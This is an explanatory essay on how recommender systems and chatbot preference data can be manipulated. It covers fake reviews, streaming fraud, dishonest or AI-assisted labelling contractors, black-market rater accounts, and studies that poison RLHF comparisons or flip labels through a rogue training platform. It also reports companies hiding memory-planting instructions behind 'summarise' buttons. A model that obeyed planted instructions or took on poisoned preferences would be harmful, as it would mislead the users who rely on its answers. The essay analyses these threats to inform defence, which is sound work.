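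Michael O'Mahony and colleagues at University College Dublin studied such attacks from 2002 and distinguished "push" attacks, which promote an item, from "nuke" attacks, which demote it. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Shyong Lam and John Riedl added fake profiles to a large set of real film ratings. Methods that matched similar users were easier to influence than methods that matched similar items, and films with few ratings were the most exposed. The attacks hardly changed the system's overall accuracy, so an operator who watched only that figure would probably miss them. Later work by Bamshad Mobasher, Robin Burke and colleagues weakened the finding about item-matching methods by showing that fake profiles aimed at fans of one genre could influence them too.

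These studies showed that false ratings could change what a model recommended to other people. Researchers have since tested this effect on models trained on Amazon ratings. The original studies provide much less evidence about motive, because the researchers carried out the attacks themselves on stored datasets of ratings.

Cases of manipulated recommendations outside the laboratory are scarce. In December 2002, Amazon's page for a book of spiritual advice by the television preacher Pat Robertson listed a sex manual among the items other customers had also looked at. Amazon investigated and concluded that the link hadn't come from hundreds of customers visiting both pages as they shopped. It looked like a prank, but it changed an automatic recommendation and not just a number on a page. The pranksters would have needed only time and a web browser, and they gained nothing but Robertson's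 embarrassment. The pairing was so conspicuous that it exposed the prank.

Guolei Yang, Neil Zhenqiang Gong and Ying Cai deliberately tested a similar weakness in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017) and found that fake visits could influence recommendations on live services, including YouTube and eBay. The features they attacked counted which items people viewed together. That method is much simpler than OneRec's, so the result is weak evidence about a current system that learns from billions of viewings a day.

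### What fake reviews cost and earn

The record of paid manipulation is much longer for displayed ratings. A shopper who sees 4.6 stars may buy without a recommender's help, so a seller can profit from a false review even if no model learns from it.

In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca estimated how displayed ratings on the review site Yelp affected the revenue of restaurants in Seattle. Yelp rounded averages to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 showed three stars and one averaging 3.26 showed three and a half, though their customers were almost equally satisfied. By comparing restaurants just above and below these thresholds, Luca estimated that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants, and he found no measurable gain for chains, which diners already knew. An independent owner with annual sales of $1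 million could therefore expect an extra half star to add $25,000 to $45,000 in revenue.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers did so. The reviewer usually bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For around 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged about $6.

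The refund is larger than the true cost of the review, because the seller has also received the sale price. For example, a gadget might sell for $30, cost $10 to make and incur $9 in Amazon fees. The seller collects $21 and refunds $30, losing $9, and also gives away a product that cost $10. The review therefore costs $19, or $25 with a $6 commission. An honest sale earns $11, so a review without a commission pays for itself if it leads to two more sales.

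Specialist firms sold reviews at similar prices. In 2021 the British consumer organisation Which? found one that charged about £13 for a single Amazon review, £620 for 50 and £8,000 for 1,000. Sellers on Chinese shopping sites also paid for fake purchases. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Haitao Xu and colleagues infiltrated five markets for fake purchases and counted at least 219,165 tasks from more than 11,000 sellers in two months. The markets earned at least $46,438, or about 21 cents a task, on top of what the sellers paid the workers. Sellers who used these services built their reputations at least ten times faster than honest ones, and only a quarter suffered any visible penalty.

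A study by He and colleagues found that Amazon products' ratings and review counts rose after sellers began recruiting paid reviewers and fell back once they stopped. A temporary change in Amazon's policy let the researchers separate the effect of the fake reviews from that of the sellers' other activities, and they concluded that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. One-star reviews increased after sellers stopped paying, particularly for new products, which suggests that many buyers had been misled into buying poor goods.

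Fake reviews can also damage a competitor. *Promotional Reviews* (2014), by Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier, looked for signs of this by comparing hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post one, with those on Expedia, which accepted them only from people who had booked through the site. Hotels with an independent hotel nearby had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than their Expedia ratings would predict. Independent hotels, which gain more from a good rating than chains do and lose less from a scandal, also had more good reviews there than expected. The study did not observe anyone posting a fake review, and honest travellers may differ between the sites. But the pattern fits the premise that motive and access both matter, since the hotels had the same rivals on both sites while a false review on Expedia required a paid booking.

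It is harder to show that fake reviews have corrupted learned models. They directly raise a product's displayed average, which is calculated from the ratings rather than predicted by a model. They probably also affect models indirectly, because a higher average attracts real buyers, whose purchases are implicit feedback for any recommender that learns from sales. In the refund scheme, the fake reviewer's own purchase is recorded too. A seller who pays for 50 reviews may therefore corrupt a recommender without knowing it. None of these studies measured that effect separately, so the evidence that sellers have a motive to buy high ratings is much stronger than the evidence that they have a motive to corrupt a model.

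### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent retail site in February 2019. It accused Cure Encapsulations, a seller of weight-loss pills, of paying a website to post reviews on Amazon. The company's owner had told the website's operator that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. The settlement included a $12.8 million judgment, but the FTC suspended it in return for the payment of some overdue taxes and $50,000, which was a better guide than the full judgment to the risk a seller faced.

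In 2021 the Supreme Court weakened such cases further when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't use its usual route through the courts to recover money for consumers. A formal rule offered another way to make offenders pay, because the FTC can seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly break one.

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans creating, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Companies also may not present reviews by their own staff as independent, or use threats to suppress negative ones. A separate provision bans buying or selling fake followers, views and likes to exaggerate influence for commercial purposes. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If a court treated each of 50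 fake reviews as a violation, the seller would face up to $2.65 million in penalties for reviews that cost perhaps $1,000.

The size of the penalty matters less if the FTC seldom seeks it. In December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, the agency sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations. The letters were not findings that the companies had broken the rule. Sellers abroad are also hard to reach, and someone buying fake reviews leaves much less evidence by recruiting reviewers through private messages than by hiring a website.

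The rule is also narrow. It defines a consumer review as an evaluation, including a star rating without text, published on a site or platform that receives and displays such evaluations. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT goes to OpenAI and no other customer sees it, so it appears to fall outside the definition. The provision on fake followers and likes likewise concerns numbers that the public uses to judge someone's influence. False feedback that only a model learns from may still break a contract or amount to fraud, but the rule is meant to protect shoppers who read reviews.

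### Michael Smith's streaming fraud

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, received a heavier punishment under fraud law. He used bots to play songs he had uploaded to Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and collected the royalties. Streaming services generally pay from a shared pool in proportion to plays, so Smith could profit without persuading listeners or influencing recommendations, and each false play took a little money from other musicians.

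According to the 2024 indictment, Smith estimated in October 2017 that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent each, those plays would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn around $95 a month, while an individual Spotify subscription cost $9.99. Smith overestimated the rate, since his songs eventually earned about $8.1 million from billions of plays, which is at most 0.4 cents a play. Even at the lower rate, an account would earn far more than its subscription cost.

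Smith's main difficulty was avoiding attention. A streaming service would notice if one unknown song suddenly had a million plays, so he spread the fake plays over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated tracks, according to prosecutors cited by The Washington Times (2026). His suppliers included the chief executive of an AI music company, and according to the indictment they charged the greater of 15% of the streaming revenue or $2,000 a month. Smith used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). In one month of 2023 they generated 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

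A distributor flagged the plays of Smith's songs as abuse in March 2018 and threatened in October to remove the songs. Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and kept getting paid for another six years, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriting royalties from American streaming services, stopped its payments to Smith and confronted him. His representatives denied that AI had made the songs. Prosecutors charged him in September 2024.

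Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On October 6, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). Smith also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, the whole amount that prosecutors say he obtained (Curcio, 2026, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*). In March 2024, a Danish court had already sentenced a man to 18 months in prison for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

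The fraud inflated a royalty count. Some of the false plays may also have entered the services' recommendation models, but Smith had no use for that, and his method would have been a poor way to influence recommendations. Billions of plays spread over hundreds of thousands of tracks gave each track some thousands, too few to make it look popular. Someone who wanted a recommender to promote a particular song would have to concentrate the plays on it, which is the pattern Smith worked to avoid. A royalty system that pays the same for every item is therefore easier to exploit unnoticed than a model that has to learn something about a particular item.

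### From stars and streams to chatbots

In the paid schemes, false entries led fairly directly to money. Smith earned a fraction of a cent for every play, whether or not anyone heard the song. An Amazon seller could watch the average rating rise within days and compare the week's sales with the cost of the reviews. Both could start small, see what worked and spend more.

A false rating of a chatbot's answer benefits the rater only if it survives any filtering by the developer, enters the training of a future model, and changes that model's answers to other people, some of whom must then act differently. A gadget seller can see the effect of fake ratings in the product's star rating, but the effect of false chatbot ratings would be difficult to measure, because answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next, and the new model will differ from the old one in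 many other ways.

Chatbot operators also have more freedom than review sites to ignore false ratings. A review site exists to display what customers write, and if it hides honest reviews, it will annoy the people who wrote them. OpenAI can discard any thumbs-up without anyone outside noticing. The streaming services had less freedom than either, because they owed money for each recorded play.

Chatbot ratings are in some ways easier to manipulate than product reviews. Someone with a free chatbot account can leave a rating after a conversation, without the purchase that a fake Amazon review requires. Users also couldn't check a manipulated recommendation, because they can't see the ratings behind it, whereas a shopper who doubts a product's average rating can read its one-star reviews. The organisers who already recruit reviewers or run thousands of bot accounts could sell chatbot ratings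 too as soon as customers asked for them.

Ordinary businesses, not just professional criminals, will pay for fake reviews when they expect them to increase sales. Sherry He and colleagues found that sellers of a wide range of products bought fake reviews, including for products that already had many reviews and high ratings. This is good evidence that scruples won't stop the same businesses from trying to influence a chatbot. It doesn't show that they would find the attempt worthwhile, because these sellers were responding to a return they could see.

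People who want attention on X are an intermediate case. They get no fixed payment for each like, and they have to influence a learned model, but they can see how many people each post reaches. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's 2025 code release prompted informal guides to reaching a larger audience. Most of that advice is about writing posts that real people will react to, which isn't poisoning, but it shows how quickly people adapt to a ranking system once they know which reactions count. Chatbot developers keep that information private.

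## Who supplies the feedback

A judgement about a chatbot's answer may pass through several people before it is used in training, whereas a click on a video can go directly to a recommender. A contractor working at home might make the judgement, a reviewer at a labelling firm (a company that recruits raters and sells their work) might check it, and a developer might then decide whether to train on it. Other judgements come straight from users, or from public datasets that anyone can download. Some developers also process their data with training software that someone else wrote. A manipulator could try to interfere at any of these points, but would control different things at each.

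### Contractors and labelling firms

Labelling firms now recruit many professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys, and names Mercor as one of the platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

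The feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who had lost work to AI. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera, and the job offer required her to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. It stopped two days after she started. Mercor soon offered her another job, rating real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

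This secrecy makes some kinds of manipulation harder. A rater who wants to harm one AI company may not know whose model they are rating. Someone promoting a brand of headphones would care less, since a recommendation from any popular chatbot would help. But that person would still need an assignment that involved headphones, and projects can end without notice.

Katya's lists of standards aren't strictly preference data, because she wasn't choosing between outputs. They may have more influence than a choice between two answers would, because a developer can use a written standard to score every answer the model gives during training to the question it covers. But a slanted standard is easier to catch, because a reviewer can read it and object, and Katya's work did go to other people for review.

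### Users and the people who read their chats

Users control the request as well as the rating. Someone who wants to influence what ChatGPT recommends can ask about a product and rate the answer without waiting for an assignment, though they can't control whether OpenAI trains on the result.

The user and the rater may also be different people. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, though it acknowledged that some get through.

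In Project Lily, the user picks the topic and the contractor rates the conversation, whereas a user with a thumbs-up button controls both the topic and the rating. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 asks which headphones to buy, and a contractor rates 50 conversations a day without choosing which ones. That contractor would have a chance to favor a headphone brand about once every 100 working days. Internal documents show that the contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, which makes them a partial check on users who reward flattery.

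### Seventy annotators and ten thousand contractors

A dishonest rater's influence depends largely on how many other raters there are. Wu and colleagues cite a public dataset for training chatbots to be safe, with about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. If all annotators had equal workloads, four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of the dataset (4/70 = 5.7%). Four with larger workloads than average could poison more.

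The details make the example a little less alarming. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 333,963 annotated entries but only 99,734 distinct pairs, because an average of 3.34 people labelled each one. Four dishonest annotators with average workloads could have labelled up to 19% of the distinct pairs, but honest colleagues would have labelled nearly all of those too, and a majority vote would usually overrule a false label. A quality-control department also rechecked the work. An earlier version, with about 30,000 pairs, assigned only one annotator to each.

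Having several raters judge the same answers exposes a dishonest rater only if honest ones mostly agree. The BeaverTails annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time. They agreed on which answers were less harmful only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between two answers at random.

Each annotator in a pool of 70 supplies 1.4% of the labels on average, well above the 0.3% that was enough for the attack in the most extreme experiment by Wu and colleagues. However, the simulated attacker could search the whole dataset for the most useful labels to flip, while an annotator can falsify labels only for the items they are assigned.

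Some of OpenAI's projects are far larger. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document that puts the number of contractors at more than ten thousand. If 10,000 people did equal amounts of work, each would supply 0.01% of the data, and about 570 of them together would supply the same share as four BeaverTails annotators.

But the total number of contractors can be misleading, because a manipulator usually cares about one subject. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 contractors are tax lawyers, and only they grade answers about tax. Each supplies an average of 5% of the feedback on tax, however many people are rating poems and recipes. Hiring specialists should improve the feedback, but it also leaves fewer people rating each subject.

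### AI-written ratings and deliberate sabotage

The contractors who spoke to Cox mostly described people cutting corners. Two of the three who worked on OpenAI projects said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said people did this "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get removed from a project. Another admitted to using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

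These people wanted to save effort, not to change a model, but they could still slant the data in a way that random ratings wouldn't. If hundreds of raters consult the same chatbot, their ratings will share its biases. They will also agree with one another, so a firm that checks raters for disagreement might count them among its most reliable.

Labelling firms have struggled to keep out even obvious rubbish. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation into a project that Scale AI, another large labelling firm, ran for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and were often paid for it. A former manager said there were "no background checks whatsoever" and recalled that the company once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Scale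 AI called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before delivering anything to customers. If so, the spam wasted Scale AI's money without affecting Google's models, but outsiders can't check how much reached customers.

Only one person in these accounts admitted to sabotage. This fourth contractor, who was anonymous and had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they had felt guilty about the work. They either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and said they sometimes picked the worst to sabotage the training. The effect is unknown, and the contractor wasn't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

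A rough calculation supports that doubt. Suppose 300 people do equal amounts of rating, and 73% of their choices favor the better of two answers. If one of them starts deliberately picking the worse answer half the time, the better answer's expected share falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who does this across all subjects also has little effect on any one of them, and disagrees with colleagues often enough to risk being caught.

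The account is more useful as evidence about access, because a person who wanted to damage AI models had a paid job rating the models' answers. The contractor had nothing to sell, so a firm watching only for commercial fraud would have had no reason to suspect them.

### Accounts for sale

Background checks achieve little if someone else then uses the account. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch found a black market in accounts at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Its *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that people use Facebook and WhatsApp groups to buy, sell and rent accounts that have already passed identity checks.

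Outlier pays according to local rates, so someone in Kenya can earn more by working through a Canadian's account, even after giving the owner a share. One Kenyan worker said that the owner of a Canadian account let him keep 50%. Workers like him have good reason to rate carefully, because poor work can get the account suspended. Their ratings may be sincere, but the labelling firm never vetted them, and someone who wanted to manipulate the preference data could get an account the same way.

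Some account sellers defraud their buyers. AlgorithmWatch's reporters agreed to buy an account for $70 and paid another $30 when the seller demanded it, but the seller then asked for $50 more instead of handing over the account. Some dealers' claims are also hard to verify. One said he got ten false accounts ready for work each day. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had identified them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also watches for suspicious behaviour. It didn't directly answer whether it could be certain who was doing the work.

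If the dealer with 40 accounts was telling the truth, his case shows that detection sometimes works. It also shows that a firm can underestimate how much of the feedback one person controls, because it counts accounts and not the people behind them. In a project with 1,000 equally active accounts, each supplies 0.1% of the ratings, but a dealer who directed 40 of them would control 4%.

States have exploited remote hiring too. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published on the website of the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, warns that North Koreans use false identities to get contracts through online platforms. Their main aim is to fund North Korea's weapons programmes, but the alert also calls them an insider threat. Rating is also remote work that people can get through online platforms, though the alert concerns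 IT workers and isn't evidence that anyone has infiltrated rating work.

### Public datasets and training platforms

The makers of a public dataset control its questions, answers and labels, and anyone who trains on it also takes on its faults. Public datasets often draw on one another. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of a dataset that Anthropic published, notes that Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails on Anthropic's data. They took questions from it but generated new answers and collected new labels, so a false label in the original wouldn't have carried over. False labels do carry over when a developer trains directly on someone else's comparisons. Outsiders can at least inspect public data, as in that audit, but not the data that OpenAI buys.

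Someone who controls the training software can manipulate the feedback without recruiting any raters. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) simulates a case in which a developer uses an outside platform to make a chatbot less hateful. The platform finds the comparisons that involve hate speech and flips the preferences in some or all of them. It leaves other comparisons unchanged, so developers working on other subjects would get normal results and the platform could keep a good reputation.

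Entezami and Naseh used 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, a quarter of which involved hate speech. They trained two small reward models and tested how often each picked the answer people had preferred. When the platform flipped every comparison about hate speech, the first model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% and the second's from 66.7% to 63.4%. When it flipped only a quarter of them, about 6% of the whole dataset, accuracy fell by two points for the first model and one point for the second, drops a developer could easily miss.

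They then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, an old language model, and scored the results with a reward model trained on the unaltered data. Flipping even a quarter of the comparisons on hate speech noticeably changed the scores, generally lowering them, though the pattern differed between versions. This is weak evidence about how hateful the answers became, because no person judged them and the scoring model disagreed with people about a third of the time. The study shows that a dishonest platform could redirect the training of a small model, with fewer than a billion parameters, but not that anyone has compromised a real platform.

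According to the paper, developers had downloaded TRL, a free library for this kind of training, more than eight million times. A developer could check such a library by comparing the labels it used with the original file, or by repeating the training with different software, but few would have a reason to.

Hackers have also corrupted LiteLLM, a popular free library that connects applications to AI services and that developers typically download millions of times a day. In March 2026, malicious code built to steal login details was found in the library and removed within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. A hacking group then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records.

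Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), and one lawsuit put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, according to The Next Web (2026). These reports describe stolen data and don't mention altered ratings. Changing ratings unnoticed would be harder than copying them, because the intruder would need permission to edit the records and the customer would have to accept the result. But unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had also exposed details of customers' secret projects, which Katya's managers had kept from her.

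Scale AI left working documents for Google, Meta, xAI and other customers in public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider found 85 of them, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They included training data and project instructions, and some were editable. The article gives no sign that anyone tampered with them. But if someone had quietly changed the rules for judging an answer, honest contractors could have produced slanted ratings just by following instructions.

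### How firms check their raters

Mercor's contracts forbid contractors to use language models for their tasks, and the company told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Other contractors review the work. The reviewers' instructions ban AI detection tools as unreliable, although supervisors at Scale AI were earlier advised to use one. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They also mustn't tell the contractors why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide.

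Most of these clues identify AI-written text, so they don't reveal a dishonest choice between two answers. Project Lily has contractors write critiques explaining their ratings, which gives a reviewer more evidence. A contractor who picks a clearly worse answer then has to invent a reason for it, but a plausible reason is easy to find when the two answers are nearly equal.

Some firms have also been accused of monitoring their contractors' computers. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that, after the breach, at least seven class actions accused Mercor of mishandling data that included biometrics and screenshots. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that plaintiffs also allege Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Euronews'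 *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) covers an accusation that Scale AI spied on its trainers. Firms could use such monitoring to detect that a contractor was pasting in text from a chatbot or that a stranger had taken over an account, but not to tell whether the contractor really preferred the answer they chose.

Developers can filter the ratings again after delivery and dilute any false ones that remain. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting data from many annotators, each of whom labels a small part. This protects well against a lone saboteur, but it makes careful vetting harder. OpenAI could test and instruct each of the 40 or so contractors who trained InstructGPT, while a firm that needs thousands of people quickly will probably know less about each of them. A former Scale AI contractor told *Inc.* that the company had "just hired everybody who could breathe."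 A larger workforce gives each rater less influence, but one person can also join it several times more easily.

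## Who would gain from false feedback, and when it would pay

Checks on raters make manipulation more expensive, but people will still attempt it if they expect to gain enough. An attempt to corrupt preference data pays if

chance of success × value of success > cost of the ratings + expected penalty

and if no other route to the same result pays better. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what it would cost.

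Suppose a seller would gain $50,000 if a popular chatbot started recommending its headphones. False ratings would cost $500 and have a 5% chance of working, so the expected gain is $2,500. There is also a 2% chance of a scandal that would cost the seller $50,000, an expected loss of $1,000. After both costs, the seller comes out $1,000 ahead on average. If the chance of success were only 2%, the seller would lose $500 on average, and at 3% it would break even.

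Halving the price of ratings would hardly change this, since it lowers the break-even chance of success only to 2.5%. The penalty matters more, because someone who risks nothing except an anonymous account would break even at 1%. But whether manipulation pays depends above all on the actual chance of success, which is the number a seller is least able to estimate, since developers don't publish how much influence ratings have.

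The value of successful manipulation also varies widely. A seller who earns $11 on each gadget needs about 4,500 extra sales to gain $50,000, while a firm that sells software to large companies may need only one sale. The motive should therefore be strongest where a single customer is worth a lot.

Wu and colleagues model only part of this comparison. They limit how many labels their attacker can flip, because fake accounts and bribes cost money, but they don't estimate what success would be worth or whether the attacker could get the same result more cheaply another way.

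### Sellers and their rivals

At least five kinds of people might want to influence a chatbot or coding assistant through its preference data. For most of them, the documented attempts to influence these systems used other methods.

| Actor | Aim | Plausible target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Promote a product | Users' ratings of shopping advice | Observed using web content and hidden instructions; conjecture for ratings |
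| Rival | Demote a competitor's product | Ratings of answers that compare products | Observed as a paid service using web content; conjecture for ratings |
| Government or political group | Shift answers on a disputed subject | Comparisons of answers about that subject | Observed using websites; conjecture for ratings |
| Criminal | Make insecure code more common | Accepted and rejected code edits | Conjecture |
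| Protester | Make a model worse | Any ratings the protester can give | Observed using web content; one contractor admitted to false ratings |

Ordinary businesses already try to influence what AI assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant a favourable instruction in an assistant's memory. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and business software, where one customer can be worth a great deal. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but the companies evidently thought them worth making.

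Other sellers use public forums. In 2026 the moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products had been spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

A campaign like that could also corrupt preference data by accident. One of the two datasets in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of preference poisoning, turns an online community's up- and down-votes into about 349,000 preference pairs for training. A company that bought votes for its posts on such a site could distort a dataset without knowing it existed. The researchers poisoned the data on purpose, by adding answers that mentioned a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. An advertiser would want much the same thing. But the study's attacker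 could write new answers, whereas a person with a thumbs-up button can only rate what the chatbot has produced.

Demoting a competitor is a harder way to make money, because the competitor's lost customers may go to someone else. This is less of a problem in a concentrated market, which is the example Wu and colleagues give. If only two firms make a product, a customome whom the chatbot steers away from one will probably buy from the other. If eleven firms of equal size make it, the manipulator pays the whole cost and gets only about a tenth of the lost sales.

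Some firms will nevertheless pay for it. In China, businesses sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of arranging online content so that chatbots cite or recommend a client. Much of this is harmless, but CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that some providers also offer "competitor-smearing", in which they feed AI systems false information about rival brands. Caixin Global's *How gamed AI answers can lead investors astray* (2026) reports that providers working for listed companies also plant damaging information about competitors, and suppress bad news about their clients. Both reports concern web content.

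### Governments and political groups

Governments can spend far more than most sellers. In August 2025 Israel signed a contract with Clock Tower X, a consultancy run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. The contract's stated purposes included influencing ChatGPT conversations. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* identified at least 11 websites that looked independent at first glance, though each carried a statement that Clock Tower X ran it on Israel's behalf. Parscale confirmed that the sites were meant to influence search engines and chatbots, and pointed out that he had disclosed the work in public filings.

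The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract's value at $46.5 million. Most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month, far too few to justify the effort if people were the main audience. The money also pays for advertising and other publicity aimed at people, so the amount spent on chatbots alone is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the campaign works. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. But disinformation experts who reviewed the news outlet Drop Site's analysis of chatbot answers and training data judged the campaign effective, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of the campaign. Both findings may be right, since a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the site it came from. Parscale's team told the news site Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined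 to share data.

A pro-Russian network called Pravda works on a larger scale. Its 150 or so websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time.

These campaigns show that governments want to shape chatbots' answers, but none of the accounts mentions false ratings. A government would be well placed to try them. It doesn't need to earn its money back, it can wait years for a result, and foreign courts have trouble punishing it. A few dozen patient raters on a disputed subject would cost very little compared with $46.5 million. The raters would still need access to the right questions, and they couldn't tell any better than a headphone seller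 whether their ratings had any effect.

### Criminals and protesters

A criminal might want a coding assistant to favour code with a flaw they could later exploit. The obvious target is the record of accepted and rejected edits that tools such as Cursor learn from. Automatic tests offer limited protection, since most check whether code works, not whether it is secure. This scenario is conjecture. Even if the assistant learned to suggest the flawed code, the criminal would still have to find out which programmers had used it, and in which programs. The hackers who corrupted the LiteLLM library put malicious code directly into software that developers were already downloading, without having to train a model first.

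Protesters want to damage models rather than profit from them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement in August 2026 that hopes to feed future models so much false and corrupted material that people stop finding them useful. Poison Fountain, a project with a similar aim, began in January. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), its organisers ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect information so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it.

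Both efforts target the text that models learn from, not ratings. A single source told The Register, a technology news site, that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies, and Futurism repeated the claim. If the source is right, people who know how chatbots are trained preferred web pages to false ratings. They may have thought web pages more effective. They may also have wanted a method that volunteers could easily use, since anyone with a website can add a link.

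Protesters could also use ratings to do harm. *RLHFPoison* (2023) simulates dishonest annotators who mislabel comparisons so that a chatbot learns to give longer answers. Longer answers use more computing power and waste readers' time, but they earn the annotator nothing, so the attack makes most sense for someone who wants to harm the developer.

The cost-benefit test deters protesters less than it deters sellers. A protester may find the act satisfying even if it fails, and the contractor who admitted to picking the worst answers was paid for doing so. But few people will spend much of their own money on a gesture. A successful protester would also hurt everyone who relies on the chatbot, which TechRadar calls collateral damage, and that risk might deter people whose quarrel is with the companies.

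### Cheaper ways to influence a chatbot

Most of these people can try to change a chatbot's answers without touching its preference data. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist, as Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) recounts. The article took him 20 minutes to write. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were all repeating its claims, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Claude wasn't fooled, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, but they seemed to take it more seriously after Germain added that it wasn't satire.

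The title of Schneier's post mentions training data, but a chatbot that repeats a web page within a day of its publication almost certainly found the page through a search. This speed lets a manipulator check the result the next morning and try again.

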